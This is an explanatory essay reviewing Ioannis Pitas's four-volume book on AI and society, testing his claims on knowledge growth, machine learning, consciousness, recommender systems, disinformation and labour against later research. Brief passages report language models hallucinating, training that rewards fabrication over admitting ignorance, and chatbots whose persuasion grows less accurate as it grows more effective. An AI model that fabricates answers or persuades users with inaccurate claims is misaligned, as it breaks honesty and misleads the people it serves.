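# Ioannis Pitas's four-volume "Artificial Intelligence Science and Society"

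## What are the four volumes, and how have they been received?

*Artificial Intelligence Science and Society* is a four-volume book for general readers by the Greek computer scientist Ioannis Pitas. He published the first edition in October 2022 through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service. The volumes, Parts A to D, deal in turn with AI and information technology, the human mind, society, and the environment. Part A is the only one he reports having revised. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made large language models (LLMs) famous, he expanded it to cover these neural networks, which learn from text to predict what comes next.

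### The author and the origins of the books

Pitas studied electrical engineering at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, received his doctorate there in 1985, and was a professor in its informatics department from 1994 to 2025. He works mainly on computer vision, the automatic analysis of images and video, and on machine learning, in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Πήτας, 2025), an article he wrote under the Greek spelling of his name for a journal of the Greek Mathematical Society, lists more than 970 papers and says he headed the university's Artificial Intelligence and Information Analysis laboratory from 1999 to 2025. He also chairs the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), a doctoral training network that had 60 member universities in 2022. He is a well-established engineer, but half of his table of contents (religion,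 geopolitics, organic farming, the anti-vaccination movement) is far from his own research.

Pitas describes the books as the result of a two-year effort, which puts the start around autumn 2020. During those two years he also began to run meetings on "AI Mellontology", from the Greek for the study of the future. Pitas (2021) invited researchers to the first, an online symposium on 15 September 2021, and asked them for views that were futuristic, "even provocative". One of his sample questions was how to quantify knowledge, its accumulation and its transfer through teaching. AI4Media's *AI Mellontology (futurology) Symposium 2022* (2022), the European research project's notice for a second meeting in Thessaloniki on 23 September 2022, repeated the question, which appeared again weeks later among those to be debated in Part A. The meetings and the books clearly share a theme and an interest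 in open questions, but it is less certain that the books grew out of the meetings. Pitas credits the two years of work, his 75 or more research projects and his role at AIDA, and does not mention the symposia.

### The four volumes

The page counts below come from *All you want to know about AI*, an announcement that Efi P (2025) posted to mailing lists on 30 October 2025 with Pitas's signature.

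| Part | Title | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *Introduction to AI Science and Information Technology* | 297 | Data, computer vision, machine learning, symbolic AI, robotics, networks, security, blockchain, LLMs |
| B | *AI Science, Mind and Humans* | 276 | Brain and senses, memory, emotion, consciousness, brain-inspired computing, medicine, personal relations |
| C | *AI Science and Society* | 335 | Privacy, media, art, education, justice, markets, labour, politics, religion, war |
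| D | *AI Science and the Environment* | 177 | Life, ecology, farming, climate, smart cities, transport, energy, space, the "law of complexity" |

The volumes total 1,085 pages under roughly 140 headings, or fewer than eight pages per heading. Part D is the most crowded, with 26 headings in 177 pages. The bookseller AbeBooks carries a description of the set as a "book/encyclopaedia", and "encyclopaedia" is the more accurate term. In an abstract for one of Pitas's lectures, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki lists sixteen grand challenges, including whether machines can become conscious and whether geoengineering can control the climate, and says that each would need an entire book. The volumes cover all sixteen and many other subjects, so readers can expect a short survey of each.

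Sources date the set differently because Pitas issued a new edition of Part A in May 2023. The first edition of Part A had 276 pages, which brought the four volumes to 1,064, and the early publicity accordingly gives "1050+" pages. The new Part A is 21 pages longer. Its table of contents differs only by a final heading on LLMs and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, so he seems to have added a chapter and kept the rest of the plan. *AI and Book Publishing* (Pitas, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists the whole set as "1070+ pages, Amazon 2023" on one slide and dates all four parts 2022 on the next. His 2025 article gives the clearest dates, with 2023 for Part A and 2022 for the other three. There is no sign of a second edition of Parts B, C or D, so their material on society, medicine and the climate predates ChatGPT.

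### AI Science and Engineering

Pitas's proposal for a new academic discipline, AI Science and Engineering, connects these different subjects. In his December lecture *AI Science and Engineering*, Pitas (2023) defines the discipline as the interdisciplinary study and construction of artificial systems that mimic or surpass human intelligence in analysing information and interacting with the world. His 2024 slides and 2025 article use nearly the same wording.

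Pitas defines the core of the discipline as machine learning and symbolic AI, the older approach that reasons with explicit symbols, logic and search. Closest to this core are technical fields such as robotics, signal and image processing, data science and network theory, followed by neuroscience, psychology, linguistics, philosophy and sociology. The lecture then moves from what AI is to the mind, society and the environment, the same order as the four volumes. The books in effect survey the discipline he would like universities to set up.

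The definition alone fits AI as most computer scientists already understand it. More contentiously, Pitas claims that AI should leave computer science and join with the study of the mind and with "social engineering", by which he means the analysis and deliberate shaping of social processes, not the deception that security specialists call by that name. His main argument is that a field can split off through specialisation without first inventing its own scientific method, as electrical and mechanical engineering did from physics, and web science and data science did from computer science. As evidence of demand, he counts 12 AI schools or departments and 59 undergraduate AI programmes worldwide at the end of 2023. He expects the change to be drastic and to come soon, and sketches a school of information science in which AI would have its own department alongside mathematics and computer engineering.

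The number of programmes is weaker evidence than it looks, because many universities offer AI degrees from within computer science departments. In the same lecture, Pitas himself asks whether AI and machine learning have a scientific methodology at all, concedes that the mix of disciplines is not yet mature, and names shallowness as a risk. The lecture's abstract notes that students cannot be polymaths and suggests two sister disciplines to share the load, one for mind and society and one for the life sciences. These concerns are sensible, and they apply to the books as much as to a curriculum.

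The computer scientist Longbing Cao used the same name before Pitas's books came out. *AI Science and Engineering* (Cao, 2022), an article in that year's first issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, presented it as a new field. The bibliography of Pitas's 2023 lecture lists only his own four volumes, so it doesn't show whether he knew of Cao's article.

Pitas describes the volumes as "self-sufficient" and says they require no mathematical or scientific background. Two of his other statements are somewhat at odds with this. In 2022 he introduced Part A as the scientific background for understanding the other three parts, which suggests that a newcomer should not start with Part C. In the 2025 article he calls it a harmful illusion that anyone can learn AI without mathematics, and prescribes calculus, linear algebra, optimisation, probability and statistics. His claims about mathematics are compatible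 if the books are for citizens who want to form an opinion and the mathematics is for people who will build the systems. Pitas does address the books to the general public, though his announcements also go out to specialists.

### What the public record can show

The full text of the volumes does not appear to be openly available online. Almost everything an outsider can learn about them comes from Pitas, through announcements with tables of contents, lectures that list the volumes as their bibliography, and articles and interviews in which he refers readers to them. This material is good evidence of which subjects the books cover and what Pitas thinks about those subjects, but poor evidence of the arguments, citations, or degree of confidence in any chapter. The 2025 article is the most helpful source on the books' content because it links particular ideas to particular volumes, such as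 the "law of complexity" to Part D and the call for a new kind of education to Part C. Views Pitas expressed in lectures in 2023 or 2024 are only weak evidence of what he published in 2022.

### Reception

No independent review of the books has turned up in English or Greek. The easy-to-find citations are Pitas's own, in his slides and the 2025 article. In his announcements, Pitas gives no sales figures. He calls the books "scientifically accurate" and says they clear up misconceptions common in the literature, but no outside critic seems to have tested such claims in print.

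Self-publishing partly explains the lack of reviews. Kindle Direct Publishing does not send manuscripts to expert referees, and it has no publicity department to send copies to newspapers and journals. In the 2024 lecture, Pitas argues that publishers now market books more than they publish them, and that their future is uncertain. He would prefer a system in which every book is free to read online, readers pay an annual fee based on how much they read, and authors receive a share in proportion to their readership. Authors would keep their rights, but he leaves the publisher's role open.

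Pitas has marketed the books himself, mostly by email. He sent the October 2025 announcement to more than forty mailing lists, on subjects from bioinformatics to economics and the history of science. The copy in one public archive has 21 views, which doesn't suggest strong interest, though it is little evidence of how many people read the announcement on the other lists.

Free lectures have been the second route. The university's press office advertised one to journalists and the public in a press release of 23 November, *Διάλεξη για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και τις κοινωνικές επιπτώσεις των εφαρμογών της* (Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, 2022), which draws on the books' questions without naming them. Another lecture, on disinformation and online information filtering, followed on 8 December. Aristotle University of Thessaloniki (2022) wrote in the invitation that the "new 1050+ page book"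 dealt with all the issues the lecture would raise. By April 2023, AI4Europe's online catalogue of European AI resources also had an entry for the lectures, *Introduction to AI Science and Society* (2023).

Aristotle University of Thessaloniki also offers a web course module of 16 lectures, lists 11 of them, and states that all come from the book. That cannot be strictly true of the first edition, since one of the 11 is about ChatGPT in university education and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. Pitas also wrote for the press in 2023, mainly about AI regulation and against a pause in research.

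All this makes the books easy to hear about, but they lack a review by someone who has read the thousand pages and has no connection to the author.

### Was the first edition "very prophetic"?

In the October 2025 announcement, Pitas calls the first edition "very prophetic" and gives two examples, the development of "Deep Arts" and the failure of the metaverse. He uses the term deep art for new works, such as paintings, that generative AI produces.

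The first example is hard to credit as a prophecy, because the development had already happened. Christie's sold a portrait made with a neural network for $432,500 in 2018. OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E in January 2021 and a much better successor, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. Midjourney opened its generator to the public in July 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September. By then a picture made with Midjourney had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair and started an international row about whether it deserved one. The book's chapters on "ex machina arts" and computational aesthetics were up to date when it came out in October 2022, which is to its credit as a self-published survey. Pitas may have written them a year or more earlier, when the subject was less obvious, but only a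 dated draft could show that. The book may also contain a more specific forecast about art that has since come true, but he has not quoted one.

He has a somewhat better claim to foresight on the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook had in mind when it renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Part C has a chapter on "meta-agoras and meta-societies", and the early publicity was sceptical, but it only posed a question: can virtual reality truly empower such societies, "or is it just a hype?" The press release of November 2022 asked more sharply whether virtual reality merely feeds an advertising trick. Neither question is a forecast, because both would have looked just as shrewd if the metaverse had succeeded. The 2025 announcement even repeats the question as an open one, a few lines below the claim to have foreseen the answer. Doubt was also common at the time. In the month the books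 appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users.

The doubters have mostly been right so far. Reality Labs, the Meta division responsible for virtual reality, had an operating loss of $17.7 billion in 2024. In January 2026 Meta began cutting about a tenth of the division's staff and closed several of its virtual-reality game studios as it moved money towards AI glasses and other wearables. The next month it said Horizon Worlds would become almost exclusively a phone product. "Failure" is a fair word for the headset-based society Meta advertised in 2021 but too strong for online worlds in general, since Roblox, a gaming platform mostly used on ordinary screens, passed 100 million daily users in 2025.

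## How do the books explain AI and compare it with the human mind?

Pitas's announcements give only headings for the subjects of Parts A and B, but he presents arguments about them in his lectures. Many of these arguments depend on how he defines data, information and knowledge.

### Data, information and knowledge

Pitas defines data as measured quantities about nature or human activity, mostly in the form of numbers. For example, a piece of music is a sequence of numbers and a digital picture is a grid of them. Information is whatever people or machines get from analysing data. He offers this definition as his own because he finds the existing ones "notoriously vague". Knowledge is familiarity with something or understanding of it, and he considers it mainly a product of reasoning. Daily temperature readings would be data, a warming trend computed from them would be information, and an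 explanation of the trend would be knowledge.

Pitas claims that data grows exponentially because more and more sensors record it without human help. Machine learning has also automated the conversion of data into information. But knowledge grows only linearly, by roughly the same amount each year, because people still produce it and pass it on themselves. He reserves the term "knowledge society" for a future in which knowledge grows exponentially too.

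Testing this would require measuring knowledge, which Pitas doesn't think anyone can do yet. Pitas measures both data and information in bits, but bits don't measure knowledge. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the number of bits in a message depends on how improbable the message is, not on how much anyone learns from it, so a screen of random static can take more bits than a page of Euclid.

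Pitas has the same doubt about AI models. In an April 2023 interview with Ellis Stewart for the technology site EM360Tech, he said that nobody can quantify what such a model knows or could know. He found it puzzling that a system with finite storage could hold an infinite amount of factual knowledge. This is less puzzling than it seems, because a model that has learned to add can answer any number of sums without storing the answers. Simple stored facts can also be counted. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on invented biographies and estimated a capacity of about two bits of fact per parameter. Their estimate is a start, but it doesn't measure understanding, the part of knowledge Pitas cares about most.

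Pitas cites encyclopaedias and a chart of the world's research publications as evidence of linear growth. Recent growth in submissions to arXiv, the online archive where scientists post papers before journal review, is far from linear. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026, so monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month from 1 October but still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

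Paper counts are probably a bad measure of knowledge. By that measure, the exponential growth that Pitas was still waiting for in 2024 has arrived. Boboris complains of "thin papers" with a narrow scope and of "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several submissions. Such papers inflate the count, while the cap lowers it. Avasthi (2026) objects that under the policy, the hours of volunteer moderators now determine how much science enters the record. The chart was a weak argument even before AI because it shows yearly output, and if yearly output rises in a straight line, the total number of papers grows faster than linearly.

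### Machine learning and language models

Pitas describes machine learning as the search for a function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the answer, and θ is a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples with the correct answers, and a program adjusts θ until f reproduces those answers as closely as possible. In face recognition, x might hold the 8,000 brightness values of a 100-by-80-pixel picture, and y might be a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position for the correct person.

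Pitas's simplest example has points from two classes scattered on a plane. The program draws a line, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0, and classifies each point by whether the left-hand side of the equation is positive or negative. The parameters are w₁, w₂ and b, and the error J is the number of points on the wrong side of the line. Pitas shows a line with J = 4, then one with J = 2, then one with J = 0. Training is then over, and the line can classify new points. The example is a good starting point for beginners because a neural network combines a great many units of this kind.

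The details are less precise. Pitas says to find the minimum with gradients, the slopes that show how the error responds to a small change in each parameter. But a count of mistakes stays flat until a point crosses the line and then jumps, so it has no useful slope. Real programs minimise a smooth substitute, such as one that grows as a point gets further onto the wrong side. In his lecture on book publishing, Pitas uses the line x₁ + 29x₂ − 50 = 0 to tell women from men by weight (x₁) and height (x₂). In kilograms and metres, a person of 50 kg and 1.5 m scores 43.5 and anyone bigger scores more, so the rule would put nearly every adult in the same class. The line could only work if the measurements were rescaled. These are slides, and the book may be more precise.

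Large language models apply the same idea to predicting the next word, with each word turned into a list of numbers. In his October 2024 lecture *AI, Society and Religion*, Pitas imagines asking ChatGPT about Mount Olympus and Greece. It might answer that Olympus is the highest mountain in Greece, which is true, the loveliest, which is sentimental, or a tropical one, which is false. Specialists call the false answer a hallucination. The example works well because the same procedure produces all three answers, with no separate step to check them against the actual mountain.

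Whether a language model answers correctly depends less on luck than it might seem. In *Large Language Models, ChatGPT and University Education*, a lecture Pitas co-wrote, Psarras, Sotireli and colleagues (2023) explain why the answers are usually right. Asked for the capital of Spain, a model replies "Madrid" rather than "death penalty" because its training text often links Spain with Madrid and also links Spain with countries, which settles the meaning of "capital". For the same reason, a model is very unlikely to call Olympus "tropical", and invented answers are a bigger danger with obscure facts. Psarras and colleagues also blame training that rewards a model for making something up when it should admit ignorance.

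### Symbolic AI and the missing fusion

Symbolic AI starts from rules that people can read, such as Pitas's example that somebody with a high fever and a cough has flu. This rule is sometimes wrong, because pneumonia can also cause those symptoms. Programmers can add exceptions, but the exceptions need exceptions of their own. Pitas writes that "Symbolic AI failed to deliver!"

Pitas still wants symbolic AI to return, and his lectures from 2022 to 2024 call for a major breakthrough in which it advances and fuses with machine learning. The reason is that, by his definitions, machine learning yields information and knowledge comes mainly from reasoning, so machines need some way of reasoning before they can produce knowledge.

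ChatGPT made him wonder whether the fusion had already happened. Efi P lists whether LLMs can reconcile the two traditions among the questions for Part A, and Pitas told Stewart that the models' apparent inferences might be "just an illusion" or might be revolutionary. A few months later, Psarras and colleagues made the hopeful case. They argued that ChatGPT had no explicit reasoning mechanism but had learned from text full of people reasoning, and that children too learn to think from countless conversations. They wrote that if a network can learn to reason from examples alone, it is a "Nobel-level breakthrough".

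The evidence on ChatGPT's reasoning in 2023 was mixed. In published tests cited in the books, it solved 28 of 30 deductive problems, but only 13 of 30 mathematical problems and 8 of 30 that required linking several facts. In the books' own example, a man asks for 2 euros, you give him 3, and ChatGPT wrongly concludes that you owe him 1.

### Is machine reasoning "not there yet"?

A week after ChatGPT came out, Pitas (2022) wrote in *Social Impact of AI Science and Engineering*, "Reasoning and knowledge production: not there yet!!!" This was a fair judgement. He used the same words in October 2024, when they were already harder to defend, because that July Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

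The line is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He steered the approach, and Claude, the company's AI model, supplied much of the later argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the certification, which took a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the Mathlib statement, not an easier version, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,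 Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

This is new knowledge by Pitas's definition, and a machine did much of the reasoning. His related claim, that people still communicate knowledge by hand, has held up better. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. The formal proof shrank much faster, to 76,000 lines by 25 November, and mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true well before most of them could explain why.

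A language model working with a proof checker fits the engineering version of the fusion Pitas called for. Psarras and colleagues wanted LLMs to have access to outside resources such as symbolic algebra, and the proof checker Lean is entirely symbolic, since it manipulates explicit statements by fixed logical rules. The network proposes steps and Lean rejects those that don't follow. But Pitas describes symbolic AI as doing the reasoning itself, through logic and search, whereas in this case Lean mostly checked ideas that came from a neural network and a mathematician.

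That gives more support to his other hope, that networks can learn to reason from examples. But it doesn't show that text alone is enough, because AI companies now also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

Other researchers still want to combine networks and logic more closely. d’Avila Garcez (2025) argues that this approach, called neurosymbolic AI, can fix the unreliability of current systems, and proposes it as an alternative to ever more computing power. The events of 2026 support the part of his argument about formal reasoning but fit the rest less well, since the system that found the proof is a large neural network of the kind he hopes to improve on. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure language models, says the big companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while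 still claiming that scale will suffice. He has a point about the tools, but if every model that uses a conventional program counts as neurosymbolic, the claim becomes very hard to refute.

Checkers also have limits. Lean can check a claim about prime numbers because someone has stated it formally, but it cannot determine whether Mount Olympus is tropical.

### Brains, bodies and conscious machines

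Pitas begins his comparison of AI with the mind with networks. He puts the brain at about 100 billion neurons with 100 trillion connections between them, and artificial networks are loosely modelled on it. He asks whether network complexity is the basis of both human and artificial intelligence, and whether it is sufficient or only necessary. Size alone isn't sufficient, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Complexity could mean something subtler, such as how the parts connect or what they can do together, but then it needs a measure. Pitas (2023), in *AI, System Complexity, Life, Intelligence and Environment*, asks for one but doesn't supply it.

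Pitas is more confident that brains and machines learn alike. Noam Chomsky had argued that human intelligence works well with little data. Psarras and colleagues call this "completely wrong", arguing that both people and machines need massive training. On language, Chomsky has the stronger case, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Pitas could reply that children also see, touch and move, and that evolution did some of the training in advance. That may be right, but it addresses how much experience of every kind a learner needs, rather than how much text.

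Pitas also considers interoception essential to human consciousness and self-consciousness. Interoception is the perception of signals from inside one's own body, such as hunger or a racing heart, and it helps keep the body in balance. He says current robots do not have it, though robots with sensors spread through their bodies come closest. He must mean more than internal sensing, since even a battery gauge gives a robot some of that.

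Pitas also rates how hard it would be to build each part of a self-aware machine. He calls memory "easy", affect (emotion) "easy?", consciousness "doable?" and "real intelligence" "difficult?" (the question marks are his). The order is surprising, because most people would put consciousness last, and he doesn't define real intelligence. If it includes original mathematics, machines have achieved it, while whether they are conscious is still an open question. In an earlier lecture, *Self-Awareness in Autonomous Systems*, Matakos and Pitas (2021) conceded that no genuine theory explains how self-awareness arises, yet held that the way to reach AGI is to build self-aware machines. This also looks doubtful, because AI has advanced a great deal since then without anyone settling what self-awareness is.

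Pitas leans towards materialism, the view that mind is something that matter does, and sees no reason why new forms of life could not have minds. He also acknowledges a difficulty: "Feeling love is different than watching the related neural activity." An engineer can build a system that monitors and reports on its own state, but whether the system feels anything is a separate question, and "doable?" can only be a guess until someone knows how to tell.

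Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, and that nobody will before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute. Expert opinion varies. He reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

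The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson hold a position closer to Pitas's remarks on interoception. They argue that consciousness requires a living system that continually makes and maintains itself, which current AI does not do. Schwitzgebel answers with an imaginary robot that looks for sunlight to recharge, detects cracks in its shell, orders spare parts and rejects counterfeit ones. This robot would maintain itself in at least a minimal sense, and he sees no good argument that consciousness requires self-maintenance anyway. Similarly, Pitas may be right that human consciousness depends on interoception, but that doesn't show that every consciousness must, and engineers could probably build a version of it into a robot.

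### Aeroplanes and birds

Pitas expects AGI to be very different from human intelligence. He says that aeroplanes differ from birds though both obey the same laws of physics, and that a computer's materials and design are just as different from a brain's. The analogy illustrates well that engineers can achieve what an animal does without copying how the animal does it. It also allows for uneven results. An airliner is faster than any bird but cannot land on a branch, and a model could similarly help prove the Riemann hypothesis yet make mistakes that a child would not.

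But the appeal to physics gives the analogy little support, because stones obey the same laws. Aerodynamics explains how the wings of both birds and aeroplanes produce lift, but there is no comparable theory of intelligence. Pitas seems to see this gap, since he asks elsewhere whether similar laws might govern human and machine learning. The analogy also doesn't help us tell whether a machine is conscious. An aeroplane that stays in the air is flying, whatever goes on inside it, whereas a machine that behaves as if it were in pain may or may not be in pain.

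Pitas also suggests that AI might come so close to human intelligence that people could no longer tell the two apart, at least at a distance or in virtual environments. In the interview with Stewart, he asked whether any difference "worth philosophically talking about" would then remain. AI and the human mind could still differ inside while behaving alike. Pitas gives a fairly clear answer when he discusses chatbots that write "I love you". He and his co-authors say that LLMs have no emotion in the human sense and call it a disgrace that LLMs give the public the impression that they do. This complaint makes sense only if it matters whether there is a feeling behind the words, even when the reader cannot tell.

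Schwitzgebel gives a practical reason to agree. Advanced AI systems may deserve rights if they are conscious, but if they only imitate consciousness, people could sacrifice human interests for machines that have none. A system built to copy human conversation will also sound conscious whether or not it is, which weakens what it says as evidence.

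## What do the books say AI does to society, the economy and the environment?

Pitas's views on the subjects of Parts C and D start from the idea that AI is humanity's response to an increasingly complex world. He explained this idea most fully in his December 2022 lecture, soon after the books came out, and repeated it in articles in 2023 and 2025.

### The complexity argument

As evidence of growing complexity, Pitas points to taller and smarter buildings, miniature devices, genetically designed plants, a rising population, and new concepts such as the internet, fake data and cryptocurrency. His argument can be laid out in six steps:

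1. The physical and social world is growing more complex, and the growth looks unstoppable.
2. A society that cannot manage its own complexity risks collapse.
3. Human brains and bodies cannot keep up unaided, because their capacity is limited and they evolve slowly.
4. AI can do much of the necessary measuring, remembering and analysing.
5. Nothing else can do enough of it in time.
6. So humanity needs AI.

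Pitas never states the fifth step outright, but the argument depends on it. He comes close in *Artificial intelligence is not the new Tower of Babel* (2023), where he calls AI and better-educated citizens "our only hope" of avoiding a "catastrophic social implosion". This is the weakest step, because societies also cope with complexity by dividing up work and by simplifying. Division of work means nobody has to understand a whole city to live in it. The standard shipping container simplified ports' work by sparing them from handling thousands of different crates and sacks.

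The argument also works better as a reason to want AI than as an explanation of why it exists. Several of Pitas's examples of complexity, such as fake data, social media and smart buildings, are themselves products of computing and AI, so AI adds to the complexity it is meant to address. It can still be a response to complexity, just as new roads are a response to traffic even if they attract more cars. But the need for AI doesn't by itself explain why anyone built it. Pitas himself says that companies built recommendation systems to sell advertising, and in the same lecture he traces rising complexity partly to competition between profit-seeking firms. That competition would explain the growth of AI without any mention of complexity.

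### One filter for search, news and dating

Nobody can absorb all the information available, so something has to select it. In Pitas's account, search engines, news editors, online shops and dating services all do this in the same way, by placing a filter between a source and a user. A recommendation system describes each item by its features and groups similar items. It then builds a profile of each user from past choices and matches items to that profile. The items may be products, films, news stories or politicians, and Pitas sees "absolutely no difference" between them in principle.

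This shows that a method for selling shoes can also be used to choose someone's political news. It fits dating less well, because a dating service has to predict two people's choices, while a shop only has to predict the buyer's. A shop can also sell the same shoe to a million people, but a dating service that ranked members by popularity would send everyone to the same few, who could not answer them all.

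Pitas considers ranking by popularity a bias, because viral and fake content also tends to be popular and because new creators struggle to get noticed. Popularity can be a useful signal. If a thousand people looking for a train timetable choose the same page, it is probably the right one. But people click on the top item partly because it is at the top, so a ranking can produce the popularity it measures. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports his concern with a controlled experiment, in which personalisation and a reward for engagement together polarised audiences and increased their consumption of ideologically extreme content.

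Pitas goes too far when he calls filtering a form of censorship. Censors try to keep material from everybody, but anyone willing to scroll can still find what a feed ranks low, even if few people are willing. He is more convincing when he says that filtering has no "universal optimization goal". Somebody has to decide whether a news feed should aim for accuracy, variety or time spent on the site, and there is no neutral algorithm for making that choice.

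### From constant stimuli to disinformation

Pitas begins his explanation of disinformation with phones and social media, which expose people to new stimuli day and night. Unfamiliar things cause fear, especially in people without the education to interpret them. He calls the result Generalized OnLine Affect and Cognition (GOLAC) disorder, a feeling of being unable to cope with the flow of information, combined with a suspicion that anything new is "fishy".

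Suspicious people then join online communities that echo their views, where emotional ideas spread more easily than reasoned ones. A chain of five or six contacts connects any two people, so these ideas can travel far and fast. Finally, companies rank posts by popularity to increase engagement and advertising income. Polarising posts and hate speech do well under this ranking, and a small militant minority can dominate the conversation.

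GOLAC is Pitas's own label, and no independent study appears to use it. It is not a diagnosis in either of the main manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, though both predate the books. Pitas doesn't give criteria for it, such as which symptoms count or how long they must last. By comparison, the ICD-11 entry for gaming disorder requires impaired control over gaming, priority for gaming over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm, normally for at least a year. Researchers can use criteria like these to count cases. Pitas complains that nobody has grasped the "immensity" of GOLAC, but nobody can know that it is immense without such a count. Online overload may well make some people anxious and distrustful, but people who are already anxious and distrustful may also look for alarming material.

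The claim about communities has better support. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a research review, describes experiments in which people held more extreme opinions and felt more hostile to the other side after talking in like-minded groups. Hostility fell after people talked in mixed groups.

Short network paths matter less than Pitas suggests, because people still have to pass the post on. If a reader is five steps away, four people in between must each share it. If each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the post gets through any single chain once in 10,000 attempts, though a popular post starts down many chains at once. The same review reports a 2023 experiment in which users saw less reshared content. Their polarised opinions did not change measurably, although polarisation should have fallen if sharing from person to person were a main cause of it.

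The best test of the last step, companies' ranking of posts, comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election and used a browser extension to change the feeds of all but a control group of 2,729, who kept the platforms' own rankings. For up to six months, the others received one of five alternatives, such as a feed with added news from credible sources or one that favoured political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

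On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to undo roughly two and a half years of the usual increase in the United States. But the effect on the study's overall index of polarisation was very small, at 0.03 standard deviations, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge or support for political violence. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarisation. The extension could not change feeds on phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect. Ranking seems to contribute to polarisation, but these results don't suggest it is the main cause.

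The experiment's results also complicate Pitas's view that profit pushes companies towards divisive content. Under the alternative rankings, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so making a feed less divisive does not necessarily reduce its use. Well-being did not change, but this is only weak evidence against GOLAC, because the experiment changed which posts people saw, while Pitas mainly blames the quantity.

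In 2023 Pitas wrote that the biggest current threat was that AI systems could deceive citizens with little education or "investigative capacity". Later experiments justify much of this concern. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) links persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and finds that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The persuasion Pitas described in 2022 depended on emotion, repetition and a crowd. A chatbot can instead persuade one person at a time with a stream of apparent facts, which even a well-educated user may not have time to check.

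### Free services and personal data

Recommendation systems need personal data, and Pitas objects to how companies obtain it. Companies give users a free search engine or chatbot in exchange for data, which they use for advertising or to train their models. Pitas calls this barter. He thinks it cheats users, because companies don't explain what they want the data for, and costs governments tax revenue. He told Stewart that such exchanges raise "multi-billion-dollar taxation issues".

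The tax argument has some merit. If a dentist treats a plumber in return for a new tap, tax authorities in many countries expect both to declare the value of what they received. Italy applied similar reasoning to social media in 2025, when it claimed about €888 million in value added tax from Meta on the grounds that free accounts are a taxable exchange for users' data. Meta disputes the claim. But the exchange has no obvious price, because everyone gets the same account however much data they provide. Pitas also links the barter to tax avoidance, but companies still owe tax on profits from the advertising that the data helps them sell.

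Pitas proposes that people use blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to help protect their data and earn money from it. The earnings would probably be small. If Meta had paid out all of its 2024 revenue, $164.5 billion, to the roughly 3.35 billion people who used its services each day, they would have received an average of about $49 each, or $4 a month. Americans would get more because advertisers pay more to reach them. A blockchain could record who had agreed to what, but it could not stop a company from keeping a copy of data it had already read.

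The proposal is also in tension with his wish to make AI-related data at least partly open to everyone, since few buyers will pay for data they can get for free. Part C may resolve this. Efi P lists how to earn from personal data as one of the questions for that volume but doesn't give the answer.

### Is AI good for workers?

In May 2023 Pitas predicted that AI's impact on labour and markets "will be very positive in the medium-long run". In another version, for EM360Tech, he added the condition "if we act on these risks". The risks he had just listed were deception and crime, which have little to do with whether workers such as translators keep their jobs. He gave no date or measure for the forecast, so it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

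Pitas has since become more specific and less optimistic. In a public lecture that December, he listed "will I lose my job to AI?" among the questions listeners would have to answer for themselves. By 2025, he thought AI affected intellectual work, especially at the lower levels, far more than manual work. He still expected new occupations to appear, but worried that young people were choosing trades over university. He compared AI to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his own children, because it threatens the scientists who made it. To keep good students at university, he suggested replacing loans with scholarships.

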